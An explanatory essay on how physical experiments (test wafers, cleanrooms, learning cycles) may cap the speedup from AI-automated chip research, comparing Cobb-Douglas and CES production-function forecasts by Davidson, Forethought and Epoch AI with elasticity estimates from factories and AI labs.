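# Physical experimentation as a limit on the gains from automating chip research

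## Which parts of chip research need a factory

Research to make computer chips faster, cheaper and more efficient takes both cognitive labor, such as designing circuits, planning experiments and analyzing results, and physical inputs, such as silicon wafers, chemicals, machines, cleanroom space and hands-on work. AI systems already do some of the cognitive labor and may eventually do all of it, but a test wafer would still need weeks or months in a factory. How much automation would speed up chip improvement therefore depends on how much of the research needs a factory, which varies greatly between kinds of research.

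### How a factory makes a chip

Chipmakers work on wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon, usually 300 millimeters across. One wafer holds from a few dozen to several thousand chips. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023) describes a sequence that begins with deposition, in which a machine lays a thin film of material on the wafer. Another machine coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. In the next step, lithography, light passes through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, and optics shrink that pattern onto the resist. The light makes parts of the resist soluble, so a chemical developer can wash them away, and etching cuts the pattern into the film underneath. At some layers, the factory fires ions into the silicon to change how well it conducts. During the process, engineers measure the wafer to check that the lines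 have the right width and the films have the right thickness.

Factories build chips one layer at a time. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, according to *How microchips are made*, a guide from the lithography machine maker ASML, and they have to line up to within nanometers. The number of process steps has grown as features have shrunk. *DML–LLM Hybrid Architecture for Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Sensor-Rich Industrial Systems* gives 200 to 500 steps for older technologies and 1,000 to 2,000 for advanced ones. Turning a design into finished chips can take more than three months.

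A speck of dust or a misaligned layer can ruin a chip, so not every chip on the wafer works. The share that works is called the yield. If 450 of a wafer's 600 chips work, the yield is 75%. A process that produces a few working chips among hundreds of defective ones proves that the idea is sound, but nobody can sell its output at a reasonable price.

A process node is one generation of manufacturing technology, with its own transistor structure, materials and machine settings. Intel's 10-nanometer process and TSMC's 2-nanometer process are examples. The nanometer figure is a marketing label and does not correspond to the size of any particular feature. Each layer of a chip needs its own mask, so a new chip needs a whole set. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) puts the cost of a set for a 2-nanometer chip at more than $30 million.

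### Design, process, tools and materials

Circuit and architecture design determines what a chip computes and how its transistors connect. NVIDIA, AMD and Qualcomm design chips but own no factories, while Intel and Samsung also manufacture theirs. Designers write the circuit as code, and software turns the code into logic gates, places the gates on the chip and routes the wires between them. Their experiments are mostly simulations. *Inside Nvidia's Emulation Lab*, CGW's 2011 report on a visit to NVIDIA's headquarters, explained that building a physical prototype for every design change was not feasible, so engineers ran the unfinished design on emulators, machines that imitate the future chip. Siemens (2026) announced that its hardware had let NVIDIA run trillions of cycles of a new design within days, before the first real chip existed.

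AI has gone furthest in this kind of chip research. Krishna and his co-authors gave their multi-agent system a short description of an AI accelerator, and in about 80 hours it chose an architecture, wrote and tested the circuit and produced a physical layout. In August 2026 the start-up Architect Labs announced that its AI system had designed and verified an accelerator in under two weeks from a specification by two human architects. That design runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, so the company could try it on real hardware without ordering wafers.

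Simulation cannot fully replace testing real chips, because it covers only the cases that someone runs. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) makes this point in arguing that faster circuit-writing does not by itself bring faster chips. It cites a 2024 industry survey in which respondents reported first-silicon success for only 14% of projects. The figure is rough, because respondents graded their own projects and a vendor paid for the survey, but it suggests that design work does not end at the computer. After tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, the designers still have to wait for chips and test them.

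The second gap is in designers' simulations, which depend on a process design kit, a set of files with the factory's layout rules and models of how its transistors behave. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for NVIDIA and many others, had issued around 4,000 such kits by 2025. Designers can do their daily work without the factory because other people have already measured the wafers. For a node that nobody has built yet, the kit is based partly on predictions.

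Those measurements come from process development, the work of finding out how to manufacture a new node. Chipmakers do most of it themselves. According to TSMC's account of 2025, engineers on A14, a node still in development, were setting up a baseline process and learning what was reducing the yield. On the 2-nanometer node, which entered volume production that year, they had moved on to raising the yield and testing reliability. These experiments are done on runs of wafers. In each round, called a learning cycle, engineers plan a change, process the wafers, measure them and decide what to try next.

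Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023), of the machine maker Lam Research, explain in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* why the right settings for plasma etching, the company's specialty, are hard to calculate. An etching machine's settings for pressure, power, gas flows and temperature allow potentially trillions of combinations. Engineers typically test about a hundred, at more than $1,000 each. The outcome depends on countless microscopic reactions among the wafer, the plasma and the parts of the machine, too many to compute from first principles to atomic accuracy. A hundred results are also too few to train an accurate statistical model.

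Simulators are useful, but they often depend on experimental data. Kanarik and colleagues used existing data to calibrate their simulator of a single step, the etching of a deep hole in silicon dioxide. In lithography, ASML's software for correcting mask patterns combines algorithms with data from test wafers, according to Li. *Advancements and challenges in inverse lithography technology*, a 2025 review, describes detailed physical models of photoresist as slow to compute, and notes that manufacturers widely use empirical models of etching, which rely on experimental data. Such models are most reliable near conditions that have already been measured, and a new node takes engineers away from those conditions.

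Tool development is the work of creating the machines that make chips. To test a new machine, engineers have to build it and run wafers through it. ASML, the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Its newest type, High NA, has optics that collect light over a wider angle and so print finer detail. Asianet Newsable reported that ASML had shipped the first fully specified model of a new High NA machine after nearly a decade of development, and that customers processed more than 400,000 wafers on High NA systems in 2025. Prototypes are also expensive. One High NA machine costs around €350 million, compared with €170 million to €200 million for an ordinary EUV machine, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*.

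Engineers do much of a tool's design on computers, where they simulate its optics and mechanics and write a great deal of control software. Dassen, in *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen*, credits the language model of the French company Mistral with a "pivotal role" in developing ASML's systems, because it helps to write code. He was explaining why ASML had bought about 11% of Mistral, so he had a reason to emphasize the model's benefits. Even with faster coding, engineers still have to build and test the optics, the light source and the vacuum system.

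Materials research looks furthest ahead. TSMC's long-range program covers materials that the company may not adopt for ten years or more, and its researchers make experimental transistors from carbon nanotubes and from sheets of material a few atoms thick. Physicists can compute many properties of an ideal crystal and rule out poor candidates before anyone makes a sample. But a computed crystal has only the defects that researchers include in the model, and a good laboratory sample may be impossible to reproduce across a whole wafer. imec, a research center in Belgium, worked on that step with TSMC and ASML, building transistors from the atom-thin materials on full 300-millimeter wafers. According to the fuller text of the announcement on Design & Reuse, 94% of the transistors worked. That share is impressive for a new material but far too low for a product, since a chip contains billions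 of transistors and needs nearly all of them to work.

A new material also has to suit the process around it. *Mechanisms of Film-Formation-Related Defects in EUV Photoresists for Sub-3 nm Nodes*, a 2026 review, describes how the chemistry of a resist limits which process settings can work, and how the needs of mass production limit which chemistry is worth making. The material and the process therefore have to be tested together. Much of this testing happens at imec, whose research cleanroom holds industrial machines from all the leading suppliers. According to imec's *Infrastructure*, chipmakers try out new technologies there, suppliers check their tools and materials, and start-ups build prototypes.

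### The chip technology feedback loop

The question matters beyond the chip industry because AI runs on chips. If AI systems design better chips, the same money buys more computing power, developers can train and run more capable AI, and that AI can do more chip research. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, calls this the chip technology feedback loop. The paper places it between a software loop, in which AI improves AI programs, and a chip production loop, in which AI and robots build more factories.

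Some companies are already trying to close the loop between AI and the hardware that runs it. Ricursive Intelligence, which gives this as its aim, has trained a language model to power its chip design platform (*Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model*). *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (2026) cites OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, announced in August 2026, as a sign that large companies are adopting design by AI agents, though OpenAI had released no details of how it designed the chip.

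Forethought's definition covers "all the cognitive research and design work" at NVIDIA, TSMC, ASML and other semiconductor companies, so it includes all four kinds of research. But AI takes over only the cognitive work. Experiments are still physical, and the loop does not require robots.

On these terms, Forethought estimates a roughly 65% chance that the loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation. Progress would keep accelerating if each doubling of research input more than doubled the computing power that a dollar buys. Forethought estimates that each doubling of input has historically produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar, a ratio known as the returns parameter. Chips also seem to have room to improve. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a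 self-described rough note, estimates that they could become about 100 times more energy-efficient within the current paradigm and about a million times more before they reach a basic physical limit.

Forethought acknowledges that the five doublings in the historical figure came from decades of adding researchers, wafers and machines together, while automation would multiply only the researchers. The figure would have to fall by four fifths before the loop stopped accelerating, and Forethought thinks it more likely than not that the drop would be smaller. Whether that is right depends on how much of the past progress came from the added wafers and machines.

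### The argument in four premises

The argument that experiments will hold automated chip research back rests on four premises:

1. Progress in chips needs experiments.
2. Thinking cannot fully replace them.
3. Their supply and speed cannot rise quickly.
4. No large gains avoid them.

The argument holds only if all four claims are true. In that case, researchers with unlimited thinking power would soon be waiting for wafers, and chips would improve only somewhat faster than they do now.

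It is hard to dispute that progress in processes, tools and materials needs physical experiments. Circuit design needs them mainly at the end, when the first chips come back from the factory.

The claim that thinking cannot "fully" replace experiments is less clear, because it can be true and still imply only a weak limit. Suppose simulation never removes the need for a final test on a real wafer, but better planning cuts the wafers needed per answer from a hundred to ten. The same cleanroom then produces ten times as many answers. This planning, such as choosing which hundred settings to test out of trillions, is cognitive labor.

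A second cleanroom lets researchers run more experiments side by side, but it doesn't make any single experiment finish sooner. Cleanroom capacity has grown slowly so far. According to *imec opens NanoIC pilot line to drive innovation in sub-2 nm SoC* (2026), imec announced a new research line in May 2024, opened 2,000 square meters of cleanroom for it in February 2026, and expects more than a hundred new tools to arrive there and at partner sites over the following five years. This is a publicly funded project built in ordinary times, and a buyer with more money and urgency might build faster. Forethought expects the quickest parts of the research loop to be automated first, and the resulting stronger AI to then find ways to speed up the slow parts.

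The fourth premise looks the most open to challenge. NVIDIA designs chips and has other companies manufacture them, yet NVIDIA (2026) reports up to 50 times more AI output per megawatt from its Blackwell systems than from the previous Hopper generation. The company credits the joint design of chips, networking and software. The figure is a best case from a document written for shareholders, and the largest gains came in tasks that need very fast responses. But even a fraction of that improvement, if it came from design alone, would be a large gain that required hardly any test wafers.

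## Two formulas for the limit that experiments set

Economists use a production function to estimate how much faster chips would improve if AI made thinking almost free while the supply of test wafers stayed the same. A production function is a formula that calculates output from quantities of inputs. For chip research, the inputs are cognitive labor and physical inputs such as test wafers, and the output is an amount of research. Forecasts of automated chip research have used two such functions. Under the milder one, more thinking always speeds up research, but ten times the thinking produces much less than ten times the research. Under the stricter one, a fixed supply of physical inputs sets a maximum speed for research, however much thinking is added.

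### What a doubling of research has bought

Both functions give only the amount of research. Forecasting chip improvements also requires the returns parameter, r, which is the number of times chip performance per dollar doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. Davidson (2023) estimated r in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, which models how quickly AI might go from being able to do a fifth of all cognitive work to being able to do all of it.

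Cumulative input means all the research that anyone has done so far. Because this total includes decades of earlier work, it responds slowly to higher spending. Davidson calculates that if growth in annual spending on chip research rose from 5% a year to 17%, the cumulative total would take about eight years to start growing faster than 10% a year.

He measured input as spending on semiconductor research, adjusted for inflation, and performance as the number of calculations that a dollar buys. Dividing the growth rate of performance per dollar by the growth rate of cumulative input gives r:

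| Period | Growth of cumulative input, per year | Growth of performance per dollar, per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 8.5% | 61% | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | 5.4% | 23% | 4.3 |
| 1970–2018 | 7.9% | 53% | 6.7 |
| 2006–2022, GPUs only | 5.4% | 28% | 5.2 |

These growth rates compound continuously, so 28% a year means performance per dollar doubles every two and a half years. Davidson's best guess is 5.2, the figure for GPUs (graphics processors), the chips that run most AI.

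With r at 5.2, doubling all the chip research ever done would make performance per dollar about 37 times better (2^5.2). Each doubling of performance takes about 14% more research than the one before it, because 2^(1/5.2) is 1.14, so ideas get harder to find in this model, but only slowly. For the economy as a whole, Davidson quotes a much lower estimate of r, about one third, which means that research input has to grow eightfold to double productivity once.

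Davidson's estimate of r has some weaknesses. It is 7.1 for the decades before 2008 but 4.3 for the decade after. It attributes all of the improvement in performance per dollar to research. It also depends on what counts as chip research. Davidson counts about $80 billion of semiconductor research in 2022, but chips also depend on materials science and electronics research that other industries pay for. He expects r to keep falling, and in his simulation it declines by the same amount with every tenfold improvement until it reaches zero at the physical limit.

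Because r reflects past growth in both thinking and physical inputs, Davidson needed a production function to estimate the effect of increasing thinking alone.

### The mild formula

The milder of the two is the Cobb–Douglas function, which economists have long used to describe how labor and capital produce goods:

research input = K^α × C^(1−α)

K stands for physical inputs and C for cognitive labor, both measured relative to today, so each starts at 1. The physical share, α, sets how much each counts, and Davidson's best guess for it is 0.3. Doubling both K and C doubles research input. With α at 0.3, doubling only C raises it by 62%, because 2^0.7 is 1.62.

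In this formula, a laboratory that spends its budget optimally spends the fraction α on physical inputs, whatever the prices, so we can estimate α from data on research spending. Davidson's 0.3 comes from figures for research in general. In those figures, labor makes up 65% of the cost, or perhaps as much as 90%, depending on how he sorted some of the categories.

With K fixed and α at 0.3, a thousand times more thinking gives 1,000^0.7, or about 126 times more research input. A million times more thinking gives about 16,000 times more. Every tenfold increase in C multiplies research input by about five, however large C already is, so fixed physical inputs reduce the benefit of more thinking but never cancel it. In practice, researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn more from each wafer. With the same number of wafers, a 126-fold rise in research input requires each wafer to support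 126 times as much research.

The same formula shows when the chip technology feedback loop would accelerate. Suppose developers spend a constant amount on running AI researchers, so that C doubles when performance per dollar doubles. Let R be cumulative research input. By the definition of r, performance per dollar is proportional to R^r, and so is C. With K fixed, the research that AI adds each year is proportional to C^(1−α), and therefore to R^(r(1−α)). As a fraction of all research so far, the year's addition is proportional to R^(r(1−α) − 1).

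If r(1−α) is greater than 1, this fraction grows as research accumulates, and progress accelerates. If it is less than 1, the fraction shrinks and progress slows, even though AI keeps getting more plentiful.

On Davidson's numbers, r(1−α) is 5.2 × 0.7, or about 3.6, which is well above 1, so the loop accelerates. One doubling of cumulative research makes chips 37 times better per dollar. The same budget then buys 37 times as much AI thinking, which makes research about 12 times faster. The next doubling needs twice as much work, but at the new speed it takes about a sixth of the time. With r at 5.2, the loop would fail to accelerate only if α were above 0.81, meaning that physical inputs accounted for more than four fifths of research cost.

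Davidson also allows for duplicated effort. A thousand research teams working at the same time will sometimes try the same idea or wait for each other's results, so they achieve less than one team working for a thousand years. He represents this by raising each year's research input to a power he puts at roughly two thirds, which reduces the 126-fold increase to about 25-fold. The condition for acceleration stays the same because past researchers also duplicated each other's work, and an r of 5.2 already reflects that.

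In a rough research note from Forethought, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) reached a similar conclusion with the same method. They started from an r of about 5 and assumed that human cognitive labor makes up 60% of the inputs to hardware research, which corresponds to an α of 0.4. Multiplying 5 by 0.6 gave returns of about 3.

They then doubled this to 6, reasoning that better chips let developers train more capable AI as well as run more of it. They reduced it to about 4 because returns fall as researchers use up the easy improvements. Finally, they lowered it by an unspecified amount to account for the view of experts who think the current chip paradigm is nearing its limits. They still judged the result comfortably above 1.

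That conclusion depends heavily on the doubling. Without it, the same reduction for falling returns would leave about 2, before any allowance for the experts' view. This is still above the threshold of 1, but a further halving would bring it down to 1. But the chip loop would not run alone. Davidson and his co-authors add up the returns of the separate loops and put the software loop at around 1. By that method, even a chip loop too weak to accelerate by itself could make the combination accelerate.

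### The strict formula

The mild formula has an odd consequence. Given enough thinking, researchers could get any amount of research out of a single wafer. The stricter formula, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution or CES function, can rule this out:

research input = [αK^ρ + (1−α)C^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The new parameter, ρ, describes how easily researchers can replace one input with the other. Economists usually report this property as the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1−ρ). As ρ approaches 0, σ approaches 1 and the CES function becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, so the mild formula is a special case of the strict one. When ρ is negative, σ is below 1, and the scarcer input increasingly determines the result.

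If K stays at 1 while C grows without limit, C^ρ approaches zero because ρ is negative. The term for cognitive labor then disappears, and research input approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ). With α at 0.3, the ceiling is about 411 times today's research speed for a ρ of −0.2, about 20 times for −0.4 and 3.3 times for −1.

The table shows research input, relative to today's, for different amounts of thinking with physical inputs fixed and α at 0.3:

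| Cognitive labor, relative to today | ρ = 0 (mild formula) | ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83) | ρ = −0.4 (σ = 0.71) | ρ = −1 (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 25 | 15 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 126 | 41 | 14 | 3.3 |
| 1,000,000 | about 16,000 | 207 | 20 | 3.3 |
| unlimited | unlimited | 411 | 20 | 3.3 |

In the first row, ten times more thinking makes research four or five times faster for each ρ between 0 and −0.4. With a million times more thinking, however, the mild formula gives about 800 times as much research as the strict formula with ρ at −0.4. A ceiling might therefore be hard to detect in the early years of automation. If chip research had become four times faster, its maximum could be 20 times today's speed, or it could have no maximum, and ordinary measurement error would hide the difference.

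The ceiling on speed also depends strongly on α, the physical share of research cost. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies the CES function to research on AI software, where computing power for experiments is the scarce input, and sets α at 0.5. Raising α from 0.3 to 0.5 lowers the ceiling from 411 to 32 when ρ is −0.2, and from 20 to about 6 when ρ is −0.4. At an α of 0.4, the share that Davidson and his co-authors assumed for chips, the ceilings are 98 and 10.

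No one has measured ρ for chip research. As a rough guide, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk estimated an elasticity of 0.7 to 0.8 between research capital and research labor across the United States, which corresponds to a ρ between −0.43 and −0.25. At an α of 0.3, the ceiling would be about 17 to 123 times today's speed.

Calculating such a ceiling means extrapolating the formula far beyond the data. Forethought notes that economists often estimate ρ in settings where the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold, whereas automation could change it by many orders of magnitude. Nobody has tested whether ρ stays constant over that range, and economists chose the CES form largely because it is easy to work with. The estimates also compare larger and smaller numbers of workers, so they are little help in predicting the effect of workers who are smarter or think faster than any before them.

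A forecaster can instead work backwards, first estimating how much faster today's laboratories could make progress with unlimited brilliant researchers but no extra equipment, then calculating the ρ that gives this ceiling. The estimate is a guess, but engineers can debate it more easily than an elasticity of 0.71 because it concerns actual laboratories.

### When acceleration stops

Under the strict formula, acceleration ends well before research reaches the ceiling. The reason is that the importance of thinking changes as thinking becomes abundant. The weight of cognitive labor, w, is its part of the sum inside the brackets:

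w = (1−α)C^ρ / [αK^ρ + (1−α)C^ρ]

A 1% increase in C raises research input by w percent. Today, with C and K both at 1, w is 1−α, or 0.7 using Davidson's numbers. Under the mild formula, w stays at that value permanently. Under the strict formula, C^ρ shrinks as C grows, so w shrinks too, and more thinking adds little to research input once there is already a great deal of it per wafer.

In the condition for acceleration, w replaces 1−α. Progress accelerates while the effective returns, r × w, are above 1 and slows down once they fall below it. With an r of 5.2, an α of 0.3 and a ρ of −0.4, effective returns start at 3.6, as in the mild case. They fall to 2.5 when cognitive labor is 10 times today's, to 1.4 at 100 times and to 0.7 at 1,000 times.

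Acceleration stops when w falls to 1/5.2, or about 0.19. With K at 1, the equation is 0.7C^ρ / (0.3 + 0.7C^ρ) = 0.19, which gives a C^ρ of about 0.102. Since ρ is −0.4, C is 0.102^(−2.5), so cognitive labor is about 300 times today's level. Putting the same 0.102 into the CES function gives a research input of (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.102)^(−2.5), which is about 12 times today's level and roughly 60% of the way to the ceiling of 20.

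If research ran at 12 times today's speed, chip improvement would speed up by less than that, because each year's research would add to a larger base. Suppose that AI starts out matching today's human researchers and that all further growth in thinking comes from better chips. To reach 300 times today's thinking, chips have to become 300 times better per dollar, which takes a tripling of cumulative research. With 12 times the research each year on a base three times as large, performance per dollar would grow about four times as fast as it does now, doubling every seven or eight months instead of every two and a half years. After this peak, each doubling would take longer than the last.

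The turning point depends heavily on ρ. At ρ = −0.2, acceleration continues until cognitive labor is about 90,000 times today's level and research is about 140 times faster. At ρ = −1, it stops when cognitive labor is 10 times today's level and research is 2.7 times faster. Acceleration also stops sooner if the physical share, α, is higher. With α at 0.4 and ρ at −0.4, it stops when cognitive labor is about 100 times today's level and research is about 6 times faster.

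The 300-fold threshold counts all cognitive labor, so developers could pass it by running more copies of their AI, before any chip has improved. Davidson finds that his best-guess settings imply enough computing power to run around 10 trillion human-level AIs by the time developers can train one. If a tiny fraction of them worked on chips, chip research would have far more than 300 times today's cognitive labor from the start. It would then jump to more than 12 times its present speed, and the loop would not accelerate after that.

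So a chip industry that fails the test for acceleration could still improve its products faster than ever before. The test measures whether progress makes further progress faster. The ceiling and the size of the initial jump matter more for the practical question of how good chips will be in five years.

Jones and Tonetti found a similar pattern in a model of a whole economy, where automation spreads through the production of both goods and ideas. Growth in the model accelerates, but remarkably slowly, because it is limited by "weak links", tasks for which other tasks are poor substitutes. Wafer processing could be a weak link in chip research.

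### Which formula the forecasts use

Davidson's report uses both formulas. He explains the hardware feedback loop with the mild one, a simplification in which physical inputs set no ceiling, and the 3.6 comes from that explanation. But the computer simulation behind his forecasts uses the strict one. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical summary of the simulation, lists three CES functions at the simulation's core, one for goods and services, one for software research and one for hardware research.

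Davidson set the strength of the bottleneck by estimating how much hardware research would speed up if AI did all cognitive tasks, in unlimited quantity, with no additional machines or equipment. His "wild guess" was about 100-fold, compared with a sixfold increase in economic output. He thought that billions of brilliant, very fast minds could do much more for research than for the supply of ordinary goods. With α at 0.3, this ceiling of 100 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.26. If physical inputs stayed fixed, the loop would accelerate until cognitive work reached about 6,000 times today's level and research was about 44 times faster.

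In the simulation, Davidson assumes that the physical inputs to hardware research (K), meaning people and equipment, grow by about 17% a year once investors recognize what AI is worth. The ceiling is proportional to K, so it would double about every four years. This makes his forecast less pessimistic than the fixed-input calculation, though 17% a year is small next to a 6,000-fold increase in thinking.

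Davidson also includes a delay between finishing hardware research and producing the new chips, since manufacturers may have to upgrade or build a factory. The model classes every task as either machine work or cognitive work, with no separate category for manual work, so a technician's repair of an etching tool has to count as one or the other. Forecasters who follow Davidson's suggestion and count manual work with the machines should use a higher α than they would based on the cost of equipment alone.

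The Forethought note uses the mild formula throughout. It multiplies r by the cognitive share, which is the calculation r(1−α) and assumes that ρ is 0 and that there is no ceiling. Davidson and colleagues also describe chip technology as "virtual", which fits circuit design much better than process development. If the strict formula were right, their returns of about 3 would hold only at the very start of automation. With their 60% share and a ρ of −0.4, returns would fall from about 3 to just below 1 by the time thinking reached 100 times today's level, before any of their other adjustments.

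The third published model is *GATE* (2025), in which the research group Epoch AI simulates how AI automation would affect the world economy. Its equation for hardware belongs to the same family as Davidson's:

growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × I^λ

H is the computing power that a dollar buys, and I is annual spending on hardware research. The constant θ sets the overall pace. The exponent φ determines how much harder progress gets as chips improve, and λ is usually below 1 to allow for duplicated effort. If spending grows at a steady rate, performance per dollar grows λ/φ times as fast, so λ/φ plays the role of r. Epoch AI multiplies the growth rate by a factor that falls from 1 to 0 as hardware nears its physical limit. The factor is one half when chips have come halfway to the limit, measured in doublings.

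*GATE* measures research input by total spending and doesn't separate thinking from physical inputs, so this equation uses neither the mild formula nor the strict one. A dollar counts the same whether a company spends it on an engineer, an AI subscription or a set of masks. Epoch AI chose total spending to keep the model simple, and because human labor will matter less as AI takes over research. A user who expects bottlenecks can choose a lower λ.

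This choice leaves out one effect that would speed up chip research and another that would slow it down. If AI makes thinking a thousand times cheaper, a research budget should buy much more research than before, but in *GATE* a million dollars has the same effect on chips whatever thinking costs. Automation can speed up chip research only by making the economy richer, so that it has more money to invest. Scarce cleanrooms and machines also never cap research in *GATE*, since an investor can always spend more. It is hard to say which omission matters more. The missing boost from cheap thinking probably matters more near the start of automation, but the missing cap could matter more later.

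*GATE* does include physical obstacles to producing computing power. The faster investors try to expand it, the more each extra unit costs, and the paper notes that a chip factory often takes 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. But these obstacles affect how many chips the world has, and the equation for better chips contains none of them. Epoch AI also warns that the results depend on the assumptions users enter and are not its own predictions.

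All three models also treat chip research as one activity with one set of parameters. The physical share must be much higher for a new etching process than for a new chip architecture. If laboratories are short of wafers and have more thinking capacity than they can use, they can shift their effort toward research that needs few wafers. An average α, taken from today's mix of projects, would then overstate the limit, by an amount that depends on how far design can improve chips while the manufacturing process stays the same.

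### Time as a missing input

The most serious omission is that neither production function accounts for time spent waiting for results. In both, a year's research depends only on the amount of thinking and physical inputs, so one hundred experiments run side by side count the same as one hundred run in a row. In process development, engineers often need the result of one experiment before they can choose the next.

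A new process step might take ten learning cycles of three months each, or 30 months in total, with wafer processing accounting for two months of each cycle. If AI researchers did all the planning and analysis instantly, the work would still take 20 months. To finish in two and a half months, the 12-fold speedup that the earlier example would suggest, they would have to succeed in a single cycle. This may be possible if they learn ten times as much from each batch of wafers, or if they predict most of the results in advance. Using a formula with an α of 0.3 and a ρ of −0.4 means assuming that they manage something equivalent.

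In both formulas, adding a second cleanroom also doubles K, even though each learning cycle takes as long as before. The number of learning cycles that fit into a year would be a better measure of K when each step depends on the one before. Money can raise that number only by making each cycle faster.

A second delay falls between designing a better chip and using it. In the derivation of the mild formula's condition, performance per dollar and the amount of AI thinking rise together, with no lag. The doublings then come so quickly that performance approaches infinity within a finite time. Davidson points out that the time needed to manufacture new chips would slow this process.

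A fixed delay rules out the runaway. If two years pass between a design and the AI that runs on it, then the AI doing research at any moment depends on designs at least two years old, and its output in the meantime is finite. Progress could still accelerate from one generation of chips to the next as long as effective returns stayed above 1. The new chips would also at first add little to the large stock of old ones. In *GATE*, for example, better hardware improves only newly bought chips, while better software improves every chip already in use.

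## How far thinking can replace experiments

Unlimited thinking might make chip research three times or several hundred times faster, depending mostly on ρ, or equivalently on the elasticity of substitution, σ. Nobody seems to have estimated either for chip research. Economists have estimated σ for factories and for AI laboratories, and two business researchers have studied how chipmakers traded off experience against experiments.

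### Estimates from factories and AI laboratories

To estimate σ, economists look at what companies do when the price of one input changes relative to the other. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines, and companies respond by using 7% more machinery per worker, σ is 0.7.

Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, did this for US manufacturing. They used census records of more than 180,000 plants to compare plants in the same industry that faced different local wages. High wages might reflect unusually productive local plants, so they repeated the analysis using only wage differences with other causes, such as a pleasant climate, which makes people accept lower pay. Inside a single plant, σ was roughly 0.3 to 0.5. For manufacturing as a whole it was higher, at 0.5 to 0.7, because when wages rise, plants that rely on machines also take business from plants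 that rely on workers. Their 2014 working paper of the same name had put the overall figure at about 0.7.

Research differs from these plants because it produces knowledge rather than goods. A researcher can sometimes skip an experiment by predicting its result, but a worker in a bottling plant can't fill a bottle without the machine. The plants also show how easily machines replace workers, whereas automated chip research would need thinking to replace machines and wafers. The two directions are equivalent in the CES function, but they may not be in real laboratories.

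Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for research itself, though in AI, where computing power for experiments plays the part that wafers play in chip research. They collected 27 yearly observations of headcounts, salaries, GPU rental prices and computing use at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They checked how computing power per employee changed as salaries rose relative to the price of computing.

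The estimate of σ depended on what counted as the physical input. When the input was raw computing power, σ was 2.58, which means that labs can easily replace computing with thinking and face no ceiling. When it was the number of experiments close to the size of a state-of-the-art model, σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

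The two results differ because computing became much cheaper relative to salaries, while near-frontier experiments became more expensive as they grew along with the models. Labs spent a rising share of their money on computing throughout. When a company spends a larger share on something that is getting cheaper, it is probably using it in place of something else, but if the price is rising, the company probably has no good alternative.

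Neither number is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on computing for experiments, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. This keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so only headcount can change the ratio of experiments to employees. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs 10%, a ratio of nine to one rather than the one to three they assumed. The error would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the labs knows whether it did. Once Whitfill and Wu allow for errors in their data, the margin of error around −0.10 extends to about 0.7, the same as in manufacturing. They also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their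 findings inconclusive.

The table converts these estimates into values of ρ and ceilings for chip research, with α set to 0.3. It includes the estimate by Growiec, McAdam and Mućk for research across the United States.

| Where economists measured substitution | σ | ρ | Ceiling, relative to today's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside individual US plants | 0.3 to 0.5 | −2.3 to −1 | 1.7 to 3.3 |
| US manufacturing as a whole | 0.5 to 0.7 | −1 to −0.43 | 3.3 to 17 |
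| US research capital and research labor | 0.7 to 0.8 | −0.43 to −0.25 | 17 to 123 |
| AI labs, near-frontier experiments | about 0 | extremely negative | about 1 |
| AI labs, raw computing power | 2.58 | 0.61 | none |

Circuit design is more like the last row, since its experiments are mostly simulations and computing keeps getting cheaper. Process development looks more like the row above it, because a full experiment on the newest node costs more than one on the previous node.

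### Chipmakers that ran fewer experiments

The closest evidence from the chip industry comes from West and Iansiti (2003), *Experience, experimentation, and the accumulation of knowledge*. They found that chip companies performed better when they generated knowledge through experiments and when they retained it through experience. Other measures of research commitment and organization were not significantly related to performance. They argue that experience and experimentation are at least partial substitutes, so a company with more of one may need less of the other. However, partial substitution is compatible with any σ above zero, so this alone rules out only σ = 0.

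In a talk in Paris, *Le rebond de l'Amérique high-tech*, West (1998) described fieldwork on 29 development projects at leading chipmakers, including Intel, Samsung and Toshiba. American companies ran four times as many experiments as Japanese ones in the same period, although comparable projects had similar budgets of around $150 million. Given ten options for a process, Japanese engineers would pick the three most promising and test those, while Americans would test all ten without analyzing them first. By the 1990s the two groups had reached similar results in memory chips, which West judged by how soon a chip came to market and how small it was.

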